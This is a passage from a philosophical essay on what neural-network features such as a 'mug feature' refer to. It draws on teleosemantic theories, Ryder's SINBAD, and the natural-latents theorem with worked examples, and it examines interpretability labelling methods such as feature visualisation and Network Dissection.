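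A network could easily be in the kimu's position. If a feature responds only to glossy highlights, and the gripper succeeded because everything glossy in its training kitchen was rigid, the feature refers to rigid bodies on Millikan's theory. But a researcher who showed the network a wet sponge would probably conclude that the feature detects gloss.

On Karen Neander's theory, the researcher is right. A perceptual state represents what the system producing it has the function of responding to, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that the system never had. A frog's eyes aren't sensitive to nutrition, so the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving". In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar explains Neander's test for which property causes a response, using cells in a toad's midbrain that are active when a worm goes past. The cells would also respond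 to something that looked right but wasn't food, such as a small, elongated piece of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not to food that didn't look right. The worm's look is therefore the property that activates the cells.

The same questions would probably have the same answers for the mug feature. It is active for a good cut-out and inactive for a mug with a towel over it, so Neander's rule selects a visible shape as the referent. That shape is much closer to the facing surface than to the solid body, and under this rule the response to the cut-out is not an error. Neander rules out light as the referent by adding that the system responds to light as a means of responding to visible shapes, not the other way round.

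Green found a consequence of her emphasis on causes, and it bears on video models. On her theory, a visual state that seems to represent one thing moving from left to right really represents something on the left and then something on the right. This is uncomfortably close to saying that vision represents only Quine's momentary stages, never the lasting object.

### Schulte's constancy condition

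Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory still doesn't explain why perception represents external objects and not light or retinal images. In one of his examples, which Garson retells, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads hunt only red insects because they need potassium. The toad's brain responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's extra clause makes the brain state mean "potassium-rich", which is the sort of hidden property she wanted to keep out of perception.

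Schulte keeps her idea that content depends on what the producer has the function of responding to, and adds three conditions. The main one is that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. Such a mechanism responds in the same way to the same property of an object while sensory stimulation varies. A toad's cells respond to an object one centimetre high whether its image covers 2 degrees of the visual field or 32, so these responses have the object in common but no single retinal pattern.

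That leaves a long list, "this pattern or that one or that one", at least one member of which *is* present every time. Schulte's naturalness condition rules out this list because it selects the least disjunctive candidate. If several candidates are equally natural, his immediacy condition selects the one nearest to the perceiver in the causal chain. For the toad, that is the insect's redness, not its potassium.

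Garson objects that constancy is only a special case of a mechanism Dretske had already described, one that turns many different inputs into one state. Constancy mechanisms seem to work within a single sense, whereas Dretske's idea also covers a rat that both sees and hears a snake. Garson adds that Schulte's argument supports the general version just as well, so Schulte needs a separate argument for restricting the theory to constancy. Schulte could reply that he only set out to explain sensory perception, but Garson considers generality a virtue in a theory.

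Garson also calls the naturalness condition ad hoc. He says Dretske needs no rule against disjunctions, because some animals do in fact keep learning new signs. His remaining objection is that immediacy solves a different problem from the distality problem, which is how the toad's state can be about the insect at all. Redness and potassium are both properties of the insect, so choosing between them settles what the toad represents the insect *as*.

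In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms are mistaken and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems of its own, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. An image model can illustrate both kinds of difficulty. Whether a system can keep learning new signs is an empirical matter, and a model with frozen weights can't. If engineers train it further, one could say that its feature has acquired a new function, rather than that it had the same referent all along.

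### Colour constancy and colour chemistry

Balthazar objects that something near the perceiver can also stay constant. Suppose two surfaces fill the whole visual field. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half. A simple visual system treats whichever region sends it the most light as white and judges the other by comparison.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reflected by A and B | How the surfaces look |
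|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B grey |
| Half as bright | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B white, A grey |

A looks white in both daylight and half-light, although the amount of light it reflects changes. This is called colour constancy. In both cases A is white, but it is also the brightest region in the incoming light. Real colour vision uses more complicated comparisons, and Balthazar argues that the same problem applies to them.

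Schulte could say that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest of several regions, which is relational. Balthazar doubts this. A material absorbs light when the light's energy exactly matches the gap between two energy levels of its electrons, so the cause in the surface is relational too. Defining colour as the disposition to reflect certain proportions of light does not help either, because electrons, vibrating molecules, or structures about as small as a wavelength of light can each produce this disposition. Philosophers disagree about whether a property with such varied physical bases is natural or really a disjunction of several properties.

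The problem is quite general for a network that takes one image at a time, since some property of the images always matches the feature's activity. But naturalness may help more with shape than with colour. "A cylinder with a handle" is short, while a description of everything that images of such cylinders share would probably be very long if it didn't mention the cylinder.

Balthazar also observes that a constancy must have been in use during selection. If lighting had never varied in a species' past, the light pattern would have been as regular a cause as the colour, even if the animal could have coped with variation. The same would apply to a network trained only on front views of mugs, even if its mug feature also responded to views from behind.

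### Does constancy select the body or its bounding surface?

Suppose a feature stays active while a camera circles a mug. If naturalness excludes lists of image patterns and lists of facing surfaces as referents, the remaining candidates are the mug's bounding surface and its solid body. Changing the viewpoint cannot show which of these the feature refers to. The immediacy condition seems to select the bounding surface, because the light reaching the camera comes from the glaze and not from the clay underneath.

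Garson's point about the insect suggests a different answer. The mug's outer shape is a property of the mug, so the feature could refer to the solid body and represent it as having that shape. This works if the bounding surface is, in Galton's terms, a location. If the surface is instead an object, namely the layer of glaze, the glaze and the mug are two things, and immediacy is still a reason to take the glaze as the referent.

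Showing that a feature tracks an object's body, and not only its surface, requires a case where the surface changes. Peeling an orange removes its whole outer surface but leaves most of its body. A feature that followed one particular orange through the peeling would be responding to something other than the original surface or its colour. It could still be following a sequence of surfaces, but someone would have to explain what made them a sequence without mentioning the orange. Being active for both unpeeled and peeled oranges would not show that a feature follows a particular orange.

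Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) made perceptual constancies prominent in this debate. Burge uses constancies of size, shape, colour or motion to identify which systems perceive, that is, represent the world beyond their senses. He objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to bacteria and plants, where doing so explains nothing. Schulte's *Perceptual representations* (2015) combines some of Burge's insights with a theory based on the producer's function, to show that teleosemantics need not attribute representations so broadly.

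Under Burge's criterion, a feature has little claim to represent anything distal if it responds to only one arrangement of pixels, and a stronger claim if it stays active when the view and lighting change. But Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that Burge starts from sensory systems that already have suitable causal and functional connections with their surroundings. Whether an image classifier has such connections is part of the dispute.

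Some constancies in image models also come from a training method with no obvious counterpart in animals. One common way to train a model without labels is to take two crops of the same photograph, often with altered colours, and reward the model for giving them similar activations. This produces constancy across crops, but it need not produce constancy across viewpoints, because both crops of a photograph show the scene from the same viewpoint.

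### Training as a counterpart of natural selection

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an alignment forum, applies the historical idea of function to neural networks. On this view, if training optimised an activation vector to activate exactly when horses are present, the vector represents horses, even if it also activates for a cow at night. To find out what a feature represents, a researcher would have to study the pressures that shaped it in training as well as what it does now.

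These pressures have an exact form. Let $L$ be the loss, a number that measures the network's error on an example, and $f$ the activity of the mug feature. Training changes a weight $w$ that affects the loss only through $f$ by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The middle term is the amount by which the error would change if the feature were slightly more active. It depends on what later layers do with the feature, so training shapes a producer through its consumers, much as Millikan's theory requires. Training doesn't choose among rival networks, as natural selection chooses among rival animals, but many teleosemantic theories already accept learning as a source of functions.

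The training formula has no term for the mug itself, so two photographs with identical pixels and labels change the weights in the same way, even if one shows a mug and the other a cut-out. Any difference in function must therefore come from a wider history, including where the photographs came from, who labelled them, and what the network's outputs led to.

Sparse autoencoder units raise an extra difficulty because nothing in the original network uses them. A researcher who wants to argue on teleosemantic grounds that a unit refers to mugs should attribute the function to the matching direction in the original network.

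### Whose success depends on a solid body?

| System | What counts as success in training | Would a good cut-out do as well as a mug? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The output matches the label | Yes, if the labeller called it a mug |
| Self-supervised image model | The model fills in a hidden patch, or matches two crops of one photograph | Yes |
| Robot controller that learns by lifting | The thing leaves the table and stays in the gripper | No, there is no back to grip |

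The classifier's success depends on solid objects only through the people who labeled the photographs. They presumably meant real mugs, but they may have seen only the photographs. If their intentions give the feature its function, its reference derives from what they meant. That would not be the explanation in purely natural terms that Dretske and Millikan wanted.

A self-supervised model learns without labels, for example by predicting one part of its input from another. In a still photograph, a hidden patch always shows something that was visible to the camera, so filling it in correctly requires only the right facing surface, which a cut-out supplies. This counts against the argument that the model's success depends on bodies because mugs are solid and regular in shape, which is why the rest of a mug can be predicted from part of it. A video model that predicts the next frame as the camera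 moves has to get the side of the mug right before it comes into view, so its success depends on more of the bounding surface, though still not on the clay inside.

Only the robot needs something that it can pick up, but a double-walled plastic copy of the mug would do if the gripper could hold it without crushing it. The interior matters to the robot's success only through its effect on weight and strength. If the controller learned by copying recordings of human movements, success in training meant matching the recordings, which puts it in much the same position as the classifier. If it learned in a simulator, its training involved no ceramic at all. Simulators commonly store an object as a mesh of its outer surface with numbers for mass and friction, so "a bounding surface with a weight" describes fairly literally what the robot learned to lift.

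Many engineers also combine these systems by training an image model on photographs, freezing it, and training a controller to use its features. Training on lifting then shapes the controller but not the mug feature it uses. On Neander's theory, the feature keeps the function it acquired from the photographs. It is unclear whether Millikan would say that training designed the two parts to work together.

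Nicholas Shea's theory fits this arrangement better because it doesn't require a sharp division between producers and consumers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires a representational system to bring about some outcome robustly, across various inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning, contribution to the system's own survival, or deliberate design must explain why it does so, and its internal components must stand in relations to the environment that the system can exploit, such as correlations. For the robot, the outcome is lifting mugs. The feature correlates with mug images, facing surfaces and solid bodies, but only the presence of a body to grip explains why lifting succeeded. On Shea's theory, the feature therefore refers to the body. If engineers kept the frozen model because it helped the robot, they gave its feature a function by design.

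In a reply to reviewers of his *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea responds to Frances Egan's charge that his theory contains a pragmatic element he hasn't recognised. Such an element might enter if the same mug feature also supplied input to a program that writes captions, since a caption for a photograph of a mug can be correct whether or not the mug still exists. The feature would then contribute to two outcomes with different conditions for success, which raises the same question as the monkeys' two tasks did for Hacohen and Vishne.

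Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Shea's approach against the claim that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. The evidence for convergence is that different models tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that this doesn't determine what the models represent. For example, two models could have closely matching mug features because both respond to the fronts of mugs. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more chances for accidental matches and that many of the reported effects disappeared after correcting for this. Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state contributes to particular tasks and tracing the components that use it.

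### Meaning from outside, and interpretation from inside

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, take an externalist approach to meaning, explaining it by a system's history and surroundings. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. The network learned from millions of old cases in which human assessors had scored people's creditworthiness. With other training data, the same program might have come to predict political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that the score is about credit because of the network's causal history. They argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers need to abstract from the human details before applying them to AI.

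For an image classifier, a theory of this kind would connect the output "mug" to the labellers' word "mug". People use that word for whole mugs, so the output would refer to whole mugs too, and labelling a cut-out "mug" would be an error even if the network had no way to detect it. Of these theories, this one best supports the ordinary label. It is harder to apply to a feature in the middle of the network. When Lucie asks her bank what the number 13,483, the output of one middle neuron, has to do with her credit, the bank answers that the number means nothing by itself. The theory is also harder to apply to a self-supervised model, which doesn't have labels even at its output.

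Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares interpretability with a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974: how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the facts about him as a physical system. For a network, the natural starting point would be the computational facts, such as its weights, its activations, and which components affect which. If the interpreter can't also use facts about training and surroundings, any two networks with the same weights must get the same interpretation, even though they could refer to different things on the historical theories.

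Chalmers also separates the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents. If features for *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The mug feature might likewise contribute to "there is a mug here", "this is a picture of a mug" or "the mug has gone". On this view, when the feature is active in front of a poster of a mug, the network is mistaken only if it also represents that a mug is there. A researcher who records only that feature can't tell whether it does.

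A commenter on the forum dialogue proposed judging mistakes by predictions rather than by evolutionary or training history. If someone mistakes a cow for a horse at night and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, that expectation is wrong whatever the person's history. The same test can separate some of the candidate referents for a video model's features. If the mug feature leads the model to predict a rounded back when the camera moves behind a cut-out, the model has made an error about the bounding surface. If it also predicts how the thing will break when it falls, that is better evidence that it represents a solid body.

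### Swampman and the accidental network

Donald Davidson's Swampman case is a well-known objection to the historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. His friends wouldn't notice the difference, but Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so on the standard theories his brain states have no functions and represent nothing. A random number generator could also produce the exact weights of a trained image model by chance. The new model's mug feature would respond just like the original's, but on these theories it would refer to nothing. That conclusion doesn't apply to an ordinary copy of the weights, which has those weights because the trained network had them.

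Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's states have no content and reject the intuition that they do. In their view, content may depend on history even if this isn't obvious, just as water could never have existed without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think it could. Papineau replies that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, where Swampman doesn't exist. Others change the definition of function. On Bence Nanay's theory, roughly, a part has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions as soon as he exists.

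Shea takes a middle position. As Landau and Keren explain it, a new Swampman has no settled content, but he acquires some as he interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. A network with frozen weights can't learn from feedback, but it could perhaps acquire a function by design if engineers tried it in a robot, found that the robot lifted mugs, and kept the network for that purpose.

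Engineers already create a milder version of the problem when they average the weights of two trained models, as they sometimes do, and keep the result if it performs well. A mug feature in the merged network may not match any feature in either original model, and no training step adjusted it. On a historical theory, what the feature refers to may depend on what the engineers tested before they kept the network.

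## Mathematical accounts of the object as the common cause of its views

A merged network may predict photographs as well as either original network, even if its history doesn't determine what its features refer to. Another approach starts from what a network has to predict.

Suppose a camera can photograph an object on a table from 36 positions, and a network has to predict the photograph from any position given the photograph from any other. The network could learn a separate rule for each ordered pair of positions, which makes 36 × 35 = 1,260 rules. Or it could learn 36 rules for getting from a photograph to a description of the object and 36 for getting from the description to a photograph, which makes only 72. A network without room for 1,260 rules therefore gains by representing what the photographs have in common. The obvious explanation for what they have in common is that the same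 object caused them all.

### Ryder's SINBAD theory

In *On thinking of kinds* (2006), the philosopher Dan Ryder bases an account of reference on SINBAD ("Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites"), a theory of the cerebral cortex. The theory concerns pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex. Each has several main dendrites, branching trees that collect signals from thousands of other cells. According to SINBAD, each of a cell's main dendrites adjusts its connections until they all contribute equally to the cell's output.

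Dendrites usually receive different inputs, so their contributions can match consistently only if those inputs predict one another. In Ryder's example, dendrite A receives connections from a green-ball detector and a beak detector, and dendrite B from a whistle detector and a feather detector. If a whistle happens to sound as a green ball appears, both dendrites contribute 40 units and their connections stay the same. But when the next ball appears in silence, A contributes 40 and B nothing, so A weakens its connection to the ball detector. Beaks and feathers keep appearing together, so the connections to their detectors get stronger. The cell ends up active for birds, which are the reason beaks and feathers go together. Ryder calls such a reason a source of correlation.

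Another of his examples is the American quarter. Quarters have had a bird on one face and George Washington on the other, and only one face shows at a time. One dendrite has inputs from detectors for birds and for Washington, and the other from detectors for roundness and silveriness. The dendrites match if the first becomes active for either picture but not both together, and the second for things that are both round and silvery. The cell then tracks quarters whichever face is showing, although the two faces look nothing alike.

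Ryder thinks that Dretske's theory can't explain why a state refers to a kind of thing and not to "this sign of it or that one", because selection favoured states that indicated both. He proposes that evolution designed the cortex to build models of whatever it encounters, and that a cell refers to whatever explains why its dendrites match each other. The common ancestry of birds, rather than their beaks, explains why beaks and feathers go together. He compares the cortex to an imaginary machine that takes a mould of any object and produces a small replica. If a stray rock leaves a lump on a replica of an aeroplane, the replica is an inaccurate model of the aeroplane, not a model of the rock. Similarly, a dog that looks like a cat might activate a cell that is tuning to cats, and pull one of the cell's dendrites towards dogs. Later encounters with cats undo the change. The dog doesn't help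 to explain why the dendrites eventually match, so the cell refers to cats and its response to the dog was an error.

For mugs, this rule counts against the facing surface. A mug's handle appears on the left from one side and on the right from the other, and neither facing surface explains why those two views go together. The shape of the whole outside and the solid body each explain it. If the cell learned from many different mugs, the best explanation may be the kind, since people designed mugs with handles for hot drinks. Ryder notes that individuals can also be sources of correlation but leaves them out of his account.

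A self-supervised model that matches two crops of a photograph works a little like a SINBAD cell with two dendrites. But both crops share a viewpoint, so the surfaces facing the camera are enough to explain the match.

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, agrees that SINBAD shows how a cortex could develop detectors for sources of correlation, but he doubts some details. For example, the learning rule divides by the number of dendrites, which may not be available at any single dendrite. He also argues that biological function is redundant in the theory. With different initial connections, a cell that tuned to cats could have tuned to dogs and been just as useful for prediction, so its usefulness can't be what makes it refer to cats. Usher prefers to use mutual information, but that brings back the problem that layer 19 predicts a feature in layer 20 better than any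 mug does.

Usher supports his view with an experiment by Freedman and colleagues (2001), in which some neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex responded to cats during one task and to long-legged animals after the task changed. He says a historical theory should probably hold that these neurons still represented cats. Ryder can avoid this conclusion because he allows that cats may at some point stop explaining a neuron's success in matching.

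### Two conditions for a natural latent

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when two models of the same data must share a latent, which is a variable that a model uses to explain the observations but that isn't observed directly. For the camera, the observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the views, and the latent $\Lambda$ might be the kind of thing on the table.

A natural latent has to satisfy two conditions. The independence condition, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation, is that the views are independent given the latent:

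$$\Pr(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda)=\prod_{i}\Pr(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

The latent variable screens off the views from one another. In general, $C$ screens off $A$ from $B$ if $\Pr(A \mid B, C) = \Pr(A \mid C)$, which means that once we know $C$, learning $B$ doesn't change the probability of $A$.

The recovery condition, which they call redundancy, has two versions. Their earlier forum post, also called *Natural Latents*, asks that dropping any one observation should lose almost no information about the latent. The 2025 paper asks for more, namely that each observation should be enough on its own:

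$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the latent, measured in bits. The outcome of a fair coin toss has one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can measure the temperature precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

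Each condition is trivial to satisfy alone. A constant can be recovered from every view because it carries no information. A copy of one view makes that view independent of another, because the copy already determines the view it was made from. A latent that satisfies both conditions must contain everything the views share and nothing that is missing from any of them.

### What the theorem guarantees

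The theorem concerns two modellers, Alice and Bob, and has four assumptions:

1. They divide the data into the same observations.
2. Their models give the same probability to every combination of those observations.
3. Each modeller's latent makes the observations independent in that modeller's own model.
4. Alice's latent is recoverable from each observation alone.

Alice's latent is therefore a function of Bob's, so the value of his latent determines the value of hers.

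The exact case has a short proof. Alice's latent can be recovered from either view, so the two recovered values always agree. Given the value of Bob's latent, the views are independent, and so are the recovered values. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent fixes the value of Alice's. If Bob's latent can also be recovered from either view, the reverse holds too, and the two latents differ only in how they label their values.

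Given the other assumptions, recovery is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every latent Bob might choose. He could use either view itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each view alone.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If independence fails by $\epsilon_{\text{ind}}$ bits and recovery by $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{ind}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. But this bound assumes that their predictions match exactly. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a coauthor acknowledges that the theorems do not always hold when the predictions match only roughly. This is a serious limitation for interpretability, because two separately trained networks almost never make identical predictions.

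### An example with three views

Suppose an object is equally likely to be a mug or a bowl. Each of three views shows the right profile with probability 0.9, independently of the other views given the kind of object. A mug might look like a bowl when its handle is at the back.

| What is known so far | Probability of a mug | Probability that the next view is mug-like |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
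| One mug-like view | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Two mug-like views | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| One mug-like view and one bowl-like view | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The thing is a mug | 1 | 0.90, whatever else has been seen |

The object's kind screens off its views from one another, so the independence condition holds exactly. A single view doesn't screen off the others. After one mug-like view, a second mug-like view raises the probability that the next will be mug-like from 0.82 to 0.89, while a bowl-like view instead lowers it to 0.50.

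Recovery is less successful. The best guess about the kind is right 97.2% of the time with three views, but only 90% with two, because they sometimes disagree. Uncertainty about the kind starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.469 after one view, 0.258 after two and 0.138 after three, so dropping one of the three raises it by 0.120 bits. Under the stricter version of recovery, the theorem only limits the uncertainty to 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because the uncertainty was only 1 bit to begin with.

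More views greatly reduce the uncertainty about the kind. Wentworth and Lorell point out that 1,000 rolls of a biased die work better when treated as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations. If the camera takes 22 views and we treat them as two batches of 11, each batch leaves about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the kind. Bob's latent then leaves at most about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

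Recovery still isn't perfect, because 11 misleading views in a row are possible. According to the forum post, if every combination of observations has nonzero probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the observations are already independent, and then the latent carries no information.

### Kinds, bodies and details on one side

The latent in this example is a kind. It has the same value for every mug, so it can't refer to an individual mug.

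More detailed views would require a richer latent. If one view shows blue glaze, the next probably will too, so "mug" alone no longer makes the views independent. Suppose the three views show the front, the side and the back of a mug, and consider some details that vary from mug to mug:

| Detail | Does independence require it in the latent? | Is it recoverable after dropping any one view? | Is it recoverable from each view alone? |
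|---|---|---|---|
| A chip visible only from the front | No | No | No |
| A logo visible from the front and side | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glaze of one colour all round | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chip is part of the mug's outside but not of any natural latent over these views, so such a latent would describe less than the whole bounding surface. It would have to include the logo, because the logo connects the front and side views, but the logo cannot be inferred from the back view. Under the stricter version of recovery, there is therefore no natural latent for all three views, although there may be one for the front and side.

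In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell come closer to describing an individual body. They imagine a simulated teacup made of particles. If the cup is rigid, its geometry (the relative positions of its particles) can be recovered from any one moment. If it also moves about randomly for long enough, its geometry is the only thing about its early state that helps predict its much later state. The geometry is then a natural latent over moments. The cup's trajectory is likewise a natural latent over particles if the geometry is known. The word "teacup" would refer to a cluster of similar geometries, so the individual's shape is identified before the kind.

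The essay calls this a sketch with large gaps. For example, when several rigid things are present, the definition combines their geometries into one variable. A more basic problem for image models is that the sketch uses the states of particles as observations, including particles inside the clay, whereas a camera records only light from the surface. Geometry also doesn't fully identify an individual, since two cups from one mould have the same geometry and only their trajectories distinguish them.

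The theorem also does not determine what a latent refers to, because anything that varies one-to-one with a natural latent satisfies the same conditions to the same degree. If every mug-shaped thing in the data is a solid ceramic mug, then the mug's bounding surface, its solid body and, following Quine, its undetached parts all satisfy the conditions.

If the data also included double-walled plastic copies that look exactly like the ceramic mugs, the surface would no longer indicate the body beneath it. Only the shared outer shape would be recoverable from the views, not the material. If the observations also included each mug's weight and the sound of a spoon striking it, the material would affect both, and it would still be recoverable if either one were dropped. A latent that includes the material is a better candidate for the solid body, but it requires observations that a still-image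 model doesn't have.

Statisticians had a related worry long before anyone applied latents to neural networks. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name the factors in their models and then imply that they are real things. For Everitt, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, and "mug" might similarly be shorthand for correlations between views. The theorem partly answers this worry by showing that a natural latent isn't just one modeller's choice, since any model that makes the same predictions and explains the correlations must include the latent's information. However, that information is not itself the physical mug.

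A commenter on the forum post *Natural Latents* raised a different objection, to the independence condition. Women, children and other groups of people share properties that humans in general don't. To make individual people independent, the latent for "human" would have to encode all these subgroups, which is far more than the ordinary concept seems to contain. Likewise, "mug" would have to encode travel mugs and espresso cups.

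### Natural latents and trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell suggest why networks might learn natural latents. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel saves space by keeping only the information the observations share, and a system with unreliable inputs benefits from tracking information it can recover from any of them. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. They cite Huh and colleagues (2024) as evidence that different networks converge on common internal representations, but similar activations don't show that a feature satisfies either condition for a natural latent.

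The essay on semantics includes one numerical check, which used a standard clustering program rather than a neural network. The program sorted about 150 iris flowers by four measurements, in two runs with different starting points. The cluster labels carried about 1.57 bits each, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. The theorem's error bounds were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, depending on the direction. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, which the bounds don't cover.

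In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one author replied that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused". This is a reason not to treat the theorem as a finding about image models, though it doesn't rule out tests on them.

Such a test would need several views of each of many objects. To check recovery, researchers could measure how well each view predicts the feature's activity for the other views of the same object. To check independence, they could test whether the feature and a second view together predict one view better than the feature alone does. A single feature would probably fail the independence check because it is unlikely to record shape, colour and size together, so researchers might have to test a group of features. If two groups passed both checks, they would carry the same information about the views, but the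 theorem wouldn't show which group the network uses.

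## How features are labelled and how the labels are scored

Interpretability researchers usually label a feature by collecting inputs that activate it and describing what those inputs have in common. They rarely compare several views of one object first. In early studies people wrote the labels by hand. Large networks have too many features for that, so programs write the labels and other programs score them, and a high score may be the only evidence that a label is right.

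### Optimised images and strongest examples

Feature visualisation makes a picture for the feature instead of searching for one. The procedure starts with random pixels and calculates how the feature's activity would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activity, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - R(x)\big]$$

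where $f(x)$ is the feature's activity for picture $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural. Without the penalty, the result is usually a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person.

Much of the early work used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with layers such as 4c, 4d and 4e. *Feature Visualization*, an illustrated guide to picturing features, found features for wheels and dogs on leads in layer 4c, and for dog snouts and snake heads in 4d. Some neurons in 4d also responded to several unrelated things. In 4e, a deeper layer, things that activated the same neuron usually still looked alike.

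An optimised picture for the mug feature might show a dozen rims and handles floating in a grey haze. If this picture activates the feature more strongly than any photograph of a mug does, a pattern alone is enough to activate it. This doesn't show that the feature refers to the pattern, because a feature that refers to mugs could wrongly activate on the picture, just as it could on a cut-out. Optimisation can also produce pictures quite unlike any photograph. Researchers have exploited this by adding circuits to a network that make the method produce arbitrary pictures, or pictures that belong to a different unit.

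The simpler alternative is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, sort them by the feature's activity and look at the top twenty, which would be 0.002% of a million photographs. If all twenty show white mugs on wooden tables, nobody can tell from them whether a blue mug or a bare table would activate the feature at half strength.

Researchers can check a label based on the strongest activations by also looking at weaker ones. *Curve Detectors*, an essay on InceptionV1, sorted images by how strongly they activated a group of neurons that respond to curved lines. Weak activity came from edges and angles, which a curve detector would partly match anyway, and the essay concluded that any second function would have to be rare.

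A feature's label also depends on the collection its examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron in the language model BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something more complicated. Part of their explanation is that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English, so the strongest examples from one collection can suggest a different label from those in another. Similarly, photographs from a shop's website would suggest that the mug feature responds to white backgrounds.

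### Network Dissection and the outline of a mug

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's eye with a measurement. Their method suits networks in which a unit repeats one calculation at every position of a grid laid over the picture, which gives a map of where the unit is active. It works like this:

1. People outline objects, parts, materials and so on in thousands of photographs. Each outline gives a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the thing.
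2. The program collects the unit's activity at every position in every photograph, and sets a threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
3. It enlarges each activity map to the size of its photograph. The pixels above the threshold are the unit's region.
4. For each concept $c$, it divides the area that the region and the mask share by the area that they cover together, both added up over all the photographs:

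$$\mathrm{IoU}(c)=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. The unit gets the label with the highest score, as long as that score is at least 0.04.

Here $M(x)$ is the unit's region in photograph $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the mask. The name IoU stands for "intersection over union".

A threshold of 0.04 is low. On a results page from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, 110 of the 384 units in one layer pass it. The best unit for "dog" scores 0.07 and the best for "car" scores 0.05. If a unit's regions and the dog masks have the same total area, a score of 0.07 means that about 13% of the unit's regions lie on dogs. "Dog" is the best label on the list for that unit, but it is a poor description of what the unit does.

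Even a high score would not settle whether a unit refers to an object or only to its visible surface. Suppose a cereal box hides part of a mug. The visible part of the mug covers 4,000 pixels, and its full outline, including the part behind the box, would cover 6,000. One unit's region covers 3,000 pixels, of which 2,800 are on the visible part and 200 are outside the mug's full outline. A second unit marks the full outline exactly, including the 2,000 pixels that show the box.

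| Unit's region | Score against the visible part | Score against the full outline |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the visible part | 2,800/4,200 = 0.67 | 2,800/6,200 = 0.45 |
| The full outline | 4,000/6,000 = 0.67 | 6,000/6,000 = 1.00 |

Annotators outlined what they could see in the photographs, so the mask labelled "mug" covers only the mug's visible surface. The two units score equally against that mask. The second unit marks a part of the mug that isn't visible in the picture, but the method counts those 2,000 pixels as errors. Network Dissection therefore can't show that a unit refers to the body of a mug, and it would slightly discourage people from looking for such a unit.

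Masks that include hidden parts would distinguish these two units. But both kinds of mask are flat outlines, so neither has separate pixels for the back of the mug.

### Captions and CLIP

Network Dissection can only use concepts that somebody has outlined. MILAN, a method from 2022, writes short phrases instead. Its developers asked people to describe the image regions that activate various units, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit with regions $E$, MILAN looks for a description $d$ that makes

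$$\log \Pr(d \mid E) - \log \Pr(d)$$

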